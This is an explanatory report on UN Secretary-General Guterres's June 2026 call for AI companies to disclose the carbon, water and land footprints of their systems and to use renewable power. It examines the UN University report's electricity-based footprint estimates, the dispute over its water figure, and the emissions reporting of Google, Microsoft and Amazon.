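# The UN Secretary-General's June 2026 call for AI companies to disclose their environmental costs

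## What Guterres asked AI companies to do

In a speech in London on 23 June 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked every major artificial intelligence (AI) company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He called this the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. Both requests are in one sentence of the official text, *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), and what they would mean for a company depends a good deal on how one reads that sentence.

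UN University, the UN's academic arm, had published a report on 3 June, almost three weeks before the speech. In its press release on the day of the speech, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), it said the report's recommendations had inspired the announcement.

### Some basic terms

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Data centres run AI, but they also hold company records, stream films and process card payments, which is why Thomet (2026), in *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint*, wrote of warehouses that power "AI and other digital services". Electricity figures for data centres therefore cover more than AI unless otherwise stated.

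AI companies use these buildings for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, such as a question to a chatbot or an afternoon-long task for a coding agent. Inference continues to use electricity after training ends, for as long as customers use the model, so a footprint that covers only training can miss a large part of the total.

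Household electricity is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a small electric heater uses roughly one kWh in an hour. For data centres, the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A large data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses just under 0.9 TWh in a year. UNU-INWEH's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), the report behind the appeal, estimates that all the world's data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, for AI and everything else.

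A footprint is the total carbon an activity emits, or the total water or land it uses, including what its electricity supply requires. A data centre's water footprint therefore includes the water that evaporates from its cooling equipment and the water that power stations consume to generate its electricity. Carbon footprints are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

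Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, for instance in a data centre's backup generators. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, which for most data centres means grid electricity. Scope 3 covers suppliers and customers, including the factory that made the chips and the people who use the product. The distinction between Scopes 2 and 3 matters more for AI than for most industries because many AI developers rent their servers. The electricity those servers use usually appears in the server owner's Scope 2 and, if the developer reports it at all, in the developer's Scope 3.

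### The speech and its occasion

Guterres spoke at the Guildhall in the City of London during London Climate Action Week, a yearly gathering of officials, executives and campaigners. Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, hosted him as the Secretary-General's special envoy on climate, as the Daily Tribune's *UN chief to deliver climate response address* (2026) had announced. "London isn't just calling – it's cooking," Guterres told the room. Europe was in its second heatwave in two months, and France was recording its highest temperatures.

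Fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States had also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. UNifeed's *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY* (2026), a UN video report, mentions a 60-day pause in hostilities while Iranian and American negotiators met in Switzerland. Guterres cited the International Energy Agency's judgement that the resulting energy shock was as large as the oil crises of the 1970s and the turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine combined. He blamed fossil fuels for both the heat and the fuel shortage, and proposed a fast move to clean electricity to address both.

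Guterres then set out seven steps according to the official text, although S&P Global's *UN chief urges AI firms to disclose environmental impact* (2026) counts six. The first is deep emission cuts, with a separate appeal on methane, the second is a response to the energy crisis that adds no new dependence on fossil fuels, and the third concerns AI. The other four are fairness for workers and poorer countries, protection against the effects of climate change, finance, and the defence of science against disinformation. AI is on the list because Guterres regards data centres as one of the fastest-growing sources of energy demand, and the clean transition has to cover the demand they add.

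The passage on AI is short, at about 230 words. Guterres began with what he hopes AI will do for medicine, education and the climate. He then cited UN University figures showing that data centres already use more electricity than most countries, and could use more than all but five by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, although several reports of the speech applied them to "AI data centres". He argued that communities often learn little about the environmental impact of the infrastructure being built around them, sometimes in places that get few of the benefits.

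On 11 June, a group of 520 American organisations wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium on new data centres, according to ESG Dive, a trade publication on corporate sustainability. Electricity and water use were among their reasons. Developers cancelled 25 data-centre projects in the United States in 2025, up from six the year before, as local opposition grew and power became harder to get.

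### What the wording covers

Guterres had already asked for renewable power before 2026. In a New York speech on 22 July 2025, published as *Secretary-General's remarks on Climate Action*, he called on "every major tech firm" to run all data centres on 100% renewables by 2030, a deadline he kept in 2026. He also asked the industry to use water sustainably for cooling, but he did not ask anyone to publish anything. He added the request for disclosure in 2026. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, had already recommended in June 2025 that digital companies disclose the full environmental footprint of their AI operations.

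Guterres did not define "major AI company" or give a threshold in revenue, computing power or electricity use. The phrase clearly covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many data centres and rent out space on them, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have run their models largely on other companies' servers. Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026) applies his demand about power to "hyperscalers", the industry's term for owners of the largest data-centre fleets. The journalist who interviewed Guterres on stage after the speech spoke of "a handful of really big companies", mostly American, and he did not correct her. On that reading, the appeal would exclude Chinese developers and the many mid-sized firms that build data centres and lease them to others.

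The word "systems" is even vaguer. It could mean a single model, a product such as a chatbot, or everything a company runs. *Climate crisis*, Johnson's report for the UN's own news service, refers instead to the environmental impact of companies' data centres, as does Reuters' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs*. A total for data centres is easier to measure, since a building has an electricity meter and a water bill, but at a cloud company it includes everything else the servers do. A total for AI systems would answer the question people are asking, but the company would have to decide how much of each shared building's electricity and water use to attribute to AI, and outsiders would find that decision hard to check. The developer of a model that anyone may download and run also does not know how much electricity its users consume.

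Guterres's list of things to disclose includes carbon, water and land, but not electricity. The same three footprints appear in the subtitle of the UN University report, which derives them from electricity use and so didn't need to list electricity beside them. A company that followed his request literally could leave out its electricity use, the most useful number it has. For example, a company that uses 1 TWh in a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour is responsible for 400,000 tonnes of emissions. If its accounting method lets it count clean power bought elsewhere, it may publish a figure close to zero, and a reader who does not have the kilowatt-hours cannot calculate the emissions on the grid it used.

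The omission was probably an accident of drafting. In the interview, which the UN published as an automatic, unofficial transcript, Guterres said that companies owe it to the community to state how much energy, water and land they consume, but this time he left out carbon. *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (Schonhardt, 2026) also lists land, water and energy as what the initiative seeks. A sensible company would take the request to cover energy, water, land and carbon.

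The term "land" is also ambiguous. In the speech, Guterres was referring to the land that data centres occupy and the people who live near them. A land footprint, as UN University defines it, also includes the land used to supply their electricity. Solar farms and reservoirs generally need much more land per kilowatt-hour than gas plants do, so a company that did as Guterres asked on power could well report a larger land footprint afterwards.

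Guterres asked for "renewable" rather than "carbon-free" power, which excludes nuclear plants. These emit almost no carbon while running, and several of the largest companies are counting on them. St. John (2026), in *'It is time to come clean'*, explained "renewable" to Associated Press readers as technologies such as wind and solar, and named Amazon and Google among the companies whose clean-energy plans include nuclear. Guterres did not explain why he chose the narrower word. A possible reason appears in his 2025 speech, where he said nuclear would be part of the world's energy mix but could never bring electricity to the people who still lack it. That argument concerns places without a grid connection and has little bearing on data centres. On stage in London he was less strict, asking only that companies' consumption be "fully provided by clean sources of energy", which many people would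 take to include nuclear. The official text still uses "renewable", as he did when he repeated the appeal in July.

In the interview, Guterres also largely clarified what he meant by "powering" a data centre. A data centre on the public grid draws whatever mix of electricity the grid is carrying at that moment, so its owner cannot choose to use only wind power. Guterres said that companies should invest, or "make the contracts necessary", to cover their consumption, so he seems to accept companies paying for renewable generation elsewhere. He did not say how close that generation must be or whether it must run when the data centre needs it. Those two points largely determine how much a company must spend to claim that its data centre runs on renewable power.

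The request to power "every data centre" with renewables is hardest to apply to companies that rent. A developer that leases part of a data centre does not usually choose the building's electricity supplier. If the request covers only data centres a company owns, a developer that owns none has already met it. If it also covers rented ones, tenant and landlord must agree on who buys the renewable power, or both may claim the same wind farm. Guterres came closer to a workable version in Shanghai on 17 July, when he asked companies to disclose the footprint of their systems and to power "them", meaning the systems, with renewables (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity*, 2026). That wording would cover a developer's systems even when they run in a rented data centre.

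The 2030 deadline applies only to Guterres's demand about power. He set no date for the first disclosure and did not say how often companies should repeat it. Companies also do not fully control whether they can meet the power deadline. In the step before the one on AI, Guterres complained that clean energy projects sometimes wait years for a grid connection, and he asked governments to speed up planning and permits.

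### A proposal without machinery

Accounts of the day differ on whether the initiative exists yet. Guterres said "So today I am proposing" it, whereas a few minutes earlier he had said "I am launching" about his methane appeal. UN University announced a launch, and Reuters and Thomet also reported one. St. John wrote that Guterres "proposed" the initiative, and Bloomberg Law reported a plan to create one. The official text of the speech is the better authority, and the lack of operating details supports its wording. The speech, the UN University release and the UN's web page for the speech, *Special Address by the Secretary-General* (2026), contain no reporting template and no mention of a secretariat to collect the figures, a way for companies to sign up or a penalty for staying out. The page's entry on AI has the title of the UN University report, and the initiative's name does not appear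 on the page.

The UN prepared its methane appeal more thoroughly than the AI initiative. S&P Global reported that the methane appeal came with nine priority actions for 2030, a report on where the cuts could come from, and a joint statement of support from Canada and the European Union on the same day. For the AI initiative, a UN official told Schonhardt that nobody had asked the industry for its views beforehand. The UN had already worked with the industry on this subject through the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France, the ITU and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started in February 2025 with more than 90 members, 37 of them companies, according to UNEP.

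The lack of a template is the most serious of these gaps, because UN University says the initiative aims to produce figures that the public can compare across companies. Companies would need common rules on which buildings to count, how to divide the footprint of a shared server, whether to include the water that power stations use, and whether buying clean power reduces the carbon total. Companies that follow different rules will publish figures that can't be compared, even if they report honestly. The UN could build on a 2025 ITU report on how to assess AI's environmental impact, but Guterres did not refer companies to it or to any other method.

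Guterres has no power to make companies comply. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can speak, convene governments and bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but he cannot make law. Binding decisions by UN bodies apply to member states, while companies are subject to the laws of the countries where they operate. Schonhardt correctly called the initiative voluntary. One summary in Johnson's report overstates the UN plan by saying it would "require" disclosure from major AI companies.

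A Secretary-General can, however, ask governments to legislate, and Guterres did so on methane. He said that a UN satellite-alert system had sent more than 5,000 warnings of methane leaks and that only 12% had drawn a response, concluded that "voluntary action is no longer enough", and called on governments to set a global standard for oil and gas. A few minutes later he asked AI companies for voluntary action, without explaining the difference. A report by UN University researchers had also urged governments to require standardised environmental reporting from AI providers, as AFP wrote when it came out, but Guterres left that recommendation out of the London speech. In Shanghai he did ask governments to act, but only on power, urging them to follow China and other countries that already require data centres to use more renewable electricity each year.

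Guterres can only try to persuade the companies. In the interview, he suggested that openness would help the industry, because without published figures some people will claim that AI consumes much more than it does. He also expected pressure from consumers, who have a right to know the real cost of what they use, and from local authorities with data centres in their areas. In many countries, these authorities decide whether a data centre gets planning permission. On the day of the speech, a coalition of dozens of cities announced a pact to limit the environmental impact of new data centres. Asked how much the companies had responded so far, Guterres said "we will see". His term ends on 31 December 2026, and he did not say which part of the UN would pursue the matter after that.

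## The UN University report and how its figures were calculated

The numbers in the AI passage of Guterres's speech come from one 56-page report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, which UNU-INWEH, UN University's institute for water, environment and health, published on 3 June 2026. Miriam Aczel, a researcher at the institute, is the lead author. Her five co-authors include Kaveh Madani, the institute's director, and Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector and a UN under-secretary-general. The team took other organisations' estimates of how much electricity data centres use, without measuring any data centres themselves, and calculated the carbon emissions, water use and land use from generating that electricity. Madani and co-author Sanaz Chamanara had earlier applied the same approach to bitcoin mining.

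Guterres's request for disclosure closely follows the report's recommendations, although he left out energy use, which is first on UNU-INWEH's list of things to publish. The institute wants AI developers to publish their energy use and footprints in standard units, with separate figures for training, inference and different kinds of task. It also wants each footprint calculated twice, once from the local grid and once from global averages, so that readers can see how much location matters. It says governments should require such reporting, prefer low-footprint tools when they buy AI, and steer new data centres away from places with scarce water or high-carbon electricity.

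Guterres had already made the demand for renewable power a year earlier, and the text of the report recommends no such target. UNU-INWEH even questions whether running on renewables makes a data centre green, since some renewable sources need a lot of water or land.

### Electricity multiplied by a factor

The method is a multiplication. The authors took a quantity of electricity in kilowatt-hours and multiplied it by three factors: the carbon, the water and the land that go with an average kilowatt-hour somewhere in the world. Anyone can recover the factors by dividing the report's totals for 2030 by its projected electricity use, which is 945 TWh, or 945 billion kWh:

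- Carbon: 399 million tonnes of CO2e ÷ 945 billion kWh = about 422 grams per kWh.
- Water: 9.3 trillion litres ÷ 945 billion kWh = about 9.9 litres per kWh (the report's unrounded total is 9.32 trillion).
- Land: 14,500 km² ÷ 945 billion kWh = about 153 cm² per kWh, roughly the size of a postcard.

The totals for 2025 give almost the same factors. Data centres used 448 TWh that year, with a carbon footprint of 189 million tonnes, which is again 422 grams per kWh. The 2030 totals were therefore calculated as if the world's electricity will be no cleaner in 2030 than it is now. That is pessimistic for carbon, since Guterres said in the London speech that new wind and solar power had more than covered the growth in world electricity demand in 2025.

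The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects lower emissions than UNU-INWEH does from nearly the same amount of electricity. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes, but not until 2035. Part of the gap may come from how each defines emissions. UNU-INWEH uses a factor of 37 grams per kWh for Switzerland, which relies mostly on dams and nuclear plants. Those plants emit almost nothing while running, so the factor probably includes emissions from building them and producing their fuel.

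A world average also doesn't account for where data centres are. Nearly half of them are in the United States, where a kilowatt-hour of electricity has a carbon footprint 18% below the world average and a water footprint at least 43% below it. If American data centres also use nearly half of the electricity, applying the American water factor to their share would cut the global water total by about a fifth, with every other country left at the world average. The 2030 totals are best read as the footprint of 945 TWh of average world electricity, which differs somewhat from the footprint of data centres.

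### All data centres and AI alone

UNU-INWEH puts AI's share of this electricity at about 20% in 2025 and, on some projections, 40% in 2030. It estimates that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of AI's energy use and training for the rest. The table compares its figures for AI with those for all data centres. The last row gives the number of people whose basic water needs the same amount of water would meet.

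| | All data centres, 2025 | AI alone, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 448 | 93 | 945 | 378 |
| Rank if it were a country | 11th | 39th | 6th | 14th |
| Carbon (million tonnes CO2e) | 189 | 40 | 399 | 158 |
| Water (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Land (km²) | 6,900 | 1,400 | 14,500 | 5,700 |
| People's basic water needs | 620 million | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 510 million |

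On these figures, AI's electricity use quadruples in five years, while data centres' other electricity use grows by about 60%. AI would account for 285 TWh of the 497 TWh increase, or 57%.

The comparison with sub-Saharan Africa assumes 20 litres of water per person per day, a minimum for household use that excludes growing food. That is 7,300 litres per person per year, or 9.5 trillion litres for 1.3 billion people, which is close to the 9.3 trillion that UNU-INWEH attributes to data centres in 2030. At the same rate, AI's 3.7 trillion litres would supply about 510 million people.

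UNU-INWEH makes a similar comparison for electricity, calculating that 945 TWh would supply the region's homes for about five and a half years. The calculation uses a figure of 130 kWh per person per year, enough to run a small electric heater for five or six days. Almost any industry would look enormous compared with such low household use, so the comparison reflects the region's poverty as much as the electricity use of data centres.

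Guterres's three factual claims are true of data centres as a whole, but only one is also true of AI alone. At 93 TWh, AI already uses more electricity than most nations, including Finland and Belgium. In 2030, however, AI would rank behind thirteen countries, rather than the five that would rank ahead of all data centres combined. He also said data centres could by then use enough water for the basic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, but AI's share would meet the needs of about two-fifths of them.

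The report's comparisons with Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria are correct only if they use those countries' present electricity consumption. The sixth place for data centres in 2030 therefore seems to compare their projected use with what countries use today, which is another weakness of the ranking because most countries will be using more by 2030.

UN University's own publicity conflated data centres with AI before most journalists did. A subheading in its press release, republished by the UN's regional information centre in Brussels as *UN Scientists* (UNRIC, 2026), attributes the water needs of 1.3 billion people to AI, while the sentence below it correctly attributes them to data centres. Two days later, Milton called the whole 945 TWh "AI-related" in *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*. He also quoted Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher at the Australian Catholic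 University, who objected to blaming AI alone for the burden of digital infrastructure.

Guterres's wording was more careful, but he had called the buildings "AI data centres" a few lines earlier, and few listeners would have guessed that most of the 945 TWh is for work other than AI.

### How one footprint can rise as another falls

UNU-INWEH's main argument is that the carbon footprint of electricity is a poor guide to its water and land footprints. Replacing coal with bioenergy, which means burning wood, crops or waste, cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average. It also multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100, because plants need rain or irrigation and a lot of space.

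National grids show the same conflict. UNU-INWEH compares the electricity of 20 countries and territories with many data centres and mostly gives the results as percentages above or below the world average. Applied to the factors worked out above, four of them look like this:

| Electricity supply | Carbon (grams per kWh) | Water (litres per kWh) | Land (cm² per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 422 | 9.9 | 153 |
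| Brazil | about 97 | about 29 | nearly 460 |
| Sweden | about 40–50 | about 21 | about 310–610 |
| United States | about 346 | 3.4–5.6 | well below average |
| Hong Kong | about 604 | 3.4–5.6 | well below average |

Moving a data centre that uses 1 TWh a year from Hong Kong to Sweden would cut its carbon footprint from about 600,000 tonnes to less than 50,000. The water footprint of its electricity would rise from about 4 or 5 billion litres to 21 billion, and its land footprint would also grow, but a report that covered only carbon would leave out both increases.

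Hydropower accounts for much of the water footprint of Brazil and Sweden. The United Kingdom has the highest land footprint that UNU-INWEH mentions, at more than four times the world average, and the institute names bioenergy, onshore wind and hydropower as the sources that use the most land. Indonesia and India have the most carbon-intensive electricity of the 20 countries, at 62% and 51% above the average.

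Aczel said in the press release that the options that look greenest on carbon were often worse for water or land, and warned against assuming that renewables make AI clean. Her figures support this warning for hydropower and bioenergy. They are much weaker evidence against wind and solar power, which UN University gave as examples when it explained Guterres's demand, because turbines and panels need very little water to run. Wind farms cover a lot of ground, but a single land total does not show that farmers can still graze or plough most of the land between turbines, unlike land flooded by a reservoir.

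A company could meet Guterres's 2030 renewables target by switching to wood-burning power stations, but its reported water and land footprints would become many times larger. This is a good reason to publish carbon, water and land footprints together, as UNU-INWEH recommends, though it is not a strong argument against renewables.

### What the totals leave out

All these totals describe electricity generation, since UNU-INWEH's factors apply only to electricity. They leave out the water that data centres evaporate on site to cool their servers, and UNU-INWEH lists this direct cooling among the impacts it did not quantify. Some of the publicity made this unclear. The press release said that the water footprint of a kilowatt-hour comes "from cooling and power generation", which a reader could easily take to include cooling at the data centre. Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water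 consumption by 2030* presented the 9.3 trillion litres simply as water consumption.

The missing water may be small in volume but matter more to people living nearby. Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, a drought year, after earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million, and local farmers have opposed them ever since. At 9.9 litres per kWh, that is the water footprint of only 8.5 million kWh, about what a one-megawatt data centre uses in a year. People in Middenmeer noticed because the water came from their local supply, which would not have been true of evaporation from a distant reservoir.

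The totals also omit the making and disposal of equipment. Factories use energy and very pure water to make chips, and mines supply the copper, gallium, lithium, cobalt and rare earths that go into servers, batteries and power systems. UNU-INWEH describes the resulting pollution but does not convert it into footprints. It separately projects that AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030.

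The 2030 totals for carbon and land omit hardware and buildings, which makes them too low. They are also based on the assumption that the power supply will not improve, which may make them too high. Without better data, it is hard to say which error is larger.

### The dispute over the water figure

Five days after the speech, a researcher at the Maxim Institute, a public policy think tank in New Zealand, criticized the water figure. In *Is the AI water panic real?*, Scrimgeour raised several objections, including that readers would assume the UN was warning about cooling water, when most of the volume is used to generate electricity.

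His main objection concerns hydropower. He argued that water flows on after turning a dam's turbines, so people downstream can still use it. The flow into the reservoir is fixed by nature, so water that does not generate electricity for a data centre will generate it for somebody else or spill past the turbines. Closing the data centre would therefore free either the electricity or the water but not both, and a report that counts both counts the same impact twice.

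UNU-INWEH's factors are far too small to include the water that passes through turbines. The objection would be decisive if they did. A cubic metre of water falling 100 metres releases about 0.27 kWh, so a dam of that height must pass at least 3,700 litres through its turbines for each kilowatt-hour. UNU-INWEH's figure for Brazil, where hydropower dominates the grid, is about 29 litres. Studies of this kind normally count evaporation. A reservoir exposes a large surface to sun and wind, and the water it loses that way does not flow downstream. Scrimgeour treats hydropower as if it consumed no water, which is true of the turbines but ignores evaporation from the reservoir.

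By a rough estimate, half or more of the water in Guterres's comparison evaporates from reservoirs. UNU-INWEH does not split the 9.9 litres per kWh by type of power station, but it does give figures for individual grids. Singapore and Hong Kong have practically no hydropower of their own, and Australia and the United States have little. Their electricity requires between 3.4 and 5.6 litres per kWh, most of it presumably cooling water for coal, gas and nuclear plants. Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity. If all the other plants need about as much water as those four grids do, they account for 3 to 5 of the 9.9 litres. Reservoirs would then account for most of the remaining 5 to 7 litres, and bioenergy for some of the rest.

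A stronger version of Scrimgeour's argument does weaken the figure. Evaporation depends on a reservoir's surface area and the weather, and hardly at all on who buys the electricity, so a new data centre that draws on an existing dam causes almost no extra evaporation. Researchers also disagree on how to attribute the loss to electricity, because many reservoirs were built partly for irrigation or flood control, and the land beneath them lost water through its plants before the dam flooded it. An average factor assigns each unit of electricity a share of existing evaporation, so it overstates how much one more data centre reduces the water supply, unless the extra demand leads to more dams.

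Still, when a data centre uses hydropower, other customers must get their electricity from another source, often a coal or gas plant that evaporates cooling water. In a dry year, operators may have to choose between releasing water for power now and keeping it for farms and cities later. Scrimgeour's argument also does not apply to the cooling water of thermal power stations. Without hydropower and bioenergy, the 2030 total would be roughly 3 to 4.5 trillion litres, a third to a half of the published figure.

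Scrimgeour also mistakenly paired AI's 3.7 trillion litres with the figure of 1.3 billion people, which corresponds to the 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres. His version would leave each person less than 8 litres a day. The mistake also affects his comparison with California's almond crop. He described 3.7 trillion litres as little more than double the water used to grow the almonds, but the total for all data centres would be more than five times that amount.

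Scrimgeour's objection to the choice of sub-Saharan Africa is stronger. Water is too heavy to ship cheaply, so extra water in a Swedish reservoir doesn't help an African household that walks to a well. UNU-INWEH meant the comparison to show scale, and it stresses elsewhere that the effects depend on location. But a listener in London could easily have concluded that data centres were taking water from Africans. Scrimgeour adds that American data centres account for only 0.2% of the country's water consumption, and that existing rules on water rights can deal with local shortages.

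Scrimgeour ends with an error in a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that a data centre in Chile used 1,000 times as much water as the local town. According to Scrimgeour, she relied on a government report that confused litres with cubic metres, and so overstated the amount more than a thousandfold. The error supports the case for disclosure, because it would have been easy to catch if the company had published its own figure in a standard unit.

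The figure of 9.3 trillion litres is therefore a defensible estimate of the water that evaporates in generating 945 TWh of electricity from an average mix of sources, if evaporation from reservoirs is attributed to the electricity they generate. It is a poor estimate of how much water would be saved if data centres used less power, and it does not show whether the water was scarce.

### How the 945 TWh compares with newer projections

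The report appears to combine figures from two forecasters. Its figure for 2030, 945 TWh, is from a report the IEA published in April 2025. Its figure for 2025, 448 TWh, appears to come from Gartner, a research firm that UNU-INWEH credits for its estimate of AI's electricity use that year. The IEA has since put data centres' consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, which is 8% higher. With the IEA's figures for both years, consumption slightly less than doubles by 2030, instead of slightly more than doubling as in the report.

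The IEA barely changed its projection in its April 2026 update, which forecasts 950 TWh in 2030. It said investment and planned projects had surged, but shortages of chips, memory, electrical equipment and grid connections made faster growth in the next few years less likely. According to the agency, electricity use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are moving to video generation and agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. UNU-INWEH also warns that efficiency may not reduce total electricity use because cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect.

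Gartner has raised its forecast much further. A week after the UN University report came out, the Indian news agency IANS reported that Gartner expected data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. According to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), Gartner's analysts also expect power shortages, so Gartner and the IEA disagree mainly about how much those shortages will limit growth. The IEA's forecast requires growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, and Gartner's requires about 21% a year after 2026.

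Later publications support the higher projection. In November, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projected demand of 2,354 TWh by 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. BloombergNEF did the work for Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, who hosted Guterres in London. To reach that level, demand would need to grow by about 14% a year from Gartner's 1,200 TWh in 2030, or about 20% a year from the IEA's 950 TWh.

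China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites an industry report that has China's data centres alone using 774 TWh in 2030. If both that figure and the global figure of 945 TWh were right, only 171 TWh would remain for the rest of the world, including the United States, which has nearly half of all data centres. Either at least one figure must be badly wrong, or the two must be based on different definitions of a data centre.

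The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' 945 TWh would be 2.8% of that, in line with UNU-INWEH's "almost 3%". Local shares can be much larger. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015, and the grid operator has paused approvals for new ones around Dublin until 2028.

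Each footprint is a multiple of electricity use, so a higher electricity forecast raises them all in proportion. At 1,200 TWh, the report's factors would give about 507 million tonnes of CO2e, 11.8 trillion litres of water and 18,400 km² of land. AI's share may also exceed 40%. Gartner expects servers built for AI to use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026 and to overtake conventional servers by 2027. But AI would have to use almost four-fifths of Gartner's 2030 total for Guterres's comparison with 1.3 billion people to be true of AI alone.

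## What the largest data-centre companies report on electricity and carbon

The companies with the largest data-centre fleets publish their own electricity and carbon figures, separate from UNU-INWEH's outside estimate of data centres' footprint. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for about two-thirds of the power capacity in a top-15 ranking by the financial firm Jefferies, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. Google and Microsoft together used about 81 TWh in their latest reporting years, including their offices, equal to a sixth of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025.

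Google, Amazon and Microsoft all published new environmental reports within weeks of Guterres's speech, but they were not responding to him. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon's emissions is dated 21 May, and the firm signed its review of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 22 June, the day before he spoke. The three companies had already reported company-wide carbon totals for years, so his call could mostly add detail to their reporting.

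### The latest figures

The table covers calendar year 2025 for Google and Amazon. Microsoft's figures are for its fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, so they exclude six months of fast growth. The Google column comes mainly from the Alphabet review, the Microsoft column from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and the Amazon column from Amazon's sustainability report and the Ernst & Young review. Emissions are in millions of tonnes of CO2e.

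| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 43.6 | 37.0 | no total published |
| Change on previous year | +37% | +24% | – |
| Compared with base year | about 3.5 times 2019 | 3.4 times 2020 | – |
| Scope 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 15.4 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.1 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Scope 3 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 61.7 |
| Total with market-based Scope 2 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 80.9 |
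| Change on previous year | +18% (narrower total) | +27% | +16% |
| Change since base year | +62% (narrower Scope 3) | +62% | +58% |
| Total with location-based Scope 2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 98.9 |
| Outside review | Ernst & Young, limited | Deloitte, limited | Ernst & Young, limited (Scopes 1 and 2) |

Amazon's emissions are the largest because it also runs vans, trucks, aircraft and warehouses. McDonnell (2026) reported in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* that the company's total has risen for two years in a row, and that its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the data-centre buildout to keep pushing it up for years. Emissions per dollar of revenue rose 3% in 2025, after falling every year since 2019.

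Google's headline 18% growth in emissions, reported in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), appears to be based on a smaller total than the one in the table, leaving out more than 4 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts Google's Scope 3 emissions at 11.6 million tonnes, up 25% on 2024 and 62% on 2019, whereas the Alphabet review gives 15.9 million. Adding Scopes 1 and 2 to the smaller figure gives 14.5 million tonnes. Working back from the growth rates gives about 12.2 million for 2024, so the total rose by 18 or 19%.

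Microsoft also reports a second, smaller total of 20.3 million tonnes, which it uses to measure progress towards its 2030 climate goal. Under the standard rules, a company that sells a games console counts all the electricity the console will use in its lifetime. For the smaller total, Microsoft counts only the electricity used that year by consoles and laptops still in use, minus renewable power, and deducts certificates for cleaner aircraft and ship fuel. The two totals differ by less than a million tonnes, and Microsoft publishes them side by side.

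The table omits Meta because Meta (2025) covers 2024, and electricity use can change substantially in a year, as Google's did when it grew by more than a third in 2025. Axios expected Meta's next report in late summer or early autumn 2026. Meta aims to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% from 2021 levels by 2031 and to keep Scope 3 emissions from exceeding their 2021 level, according to GreentechLead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025*. A shareholder proposal, PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the company to explain how its AI expansion fits with those commitments.

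### Two ways to count the carbon in electricity

The table has two rows for Scope 2 because companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used rulebook for corporate emissions, which has two methods for bought electricity:

- Location-based emissions = electricity used on each grid × that grid's average emissions per kWh, added up over all grids.
- Market-based emissions = (electricity covered by contracts or certificates × emissions per kWh of the contracted source) + (remaining electricity × emissions per kWh of the residual mix).

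An energy certificate is a tradable record that a power plant generated one megawatt-hour from a stated source, such as wind. Americans call it a renewable energy certificate and Europeans a guarantee of origin. The plant's owner can sell the certificate with the electricity, usually through a long-term power purchase agreement, or separately to someone who doesn't buy the power. The buyer then retires it so nobody else can claim the same megawatt-hour. Wind and solar power count as zero-emission, so a company with enough suitable certificates can report market-based emissions of zero, whatever grid it draws power from.

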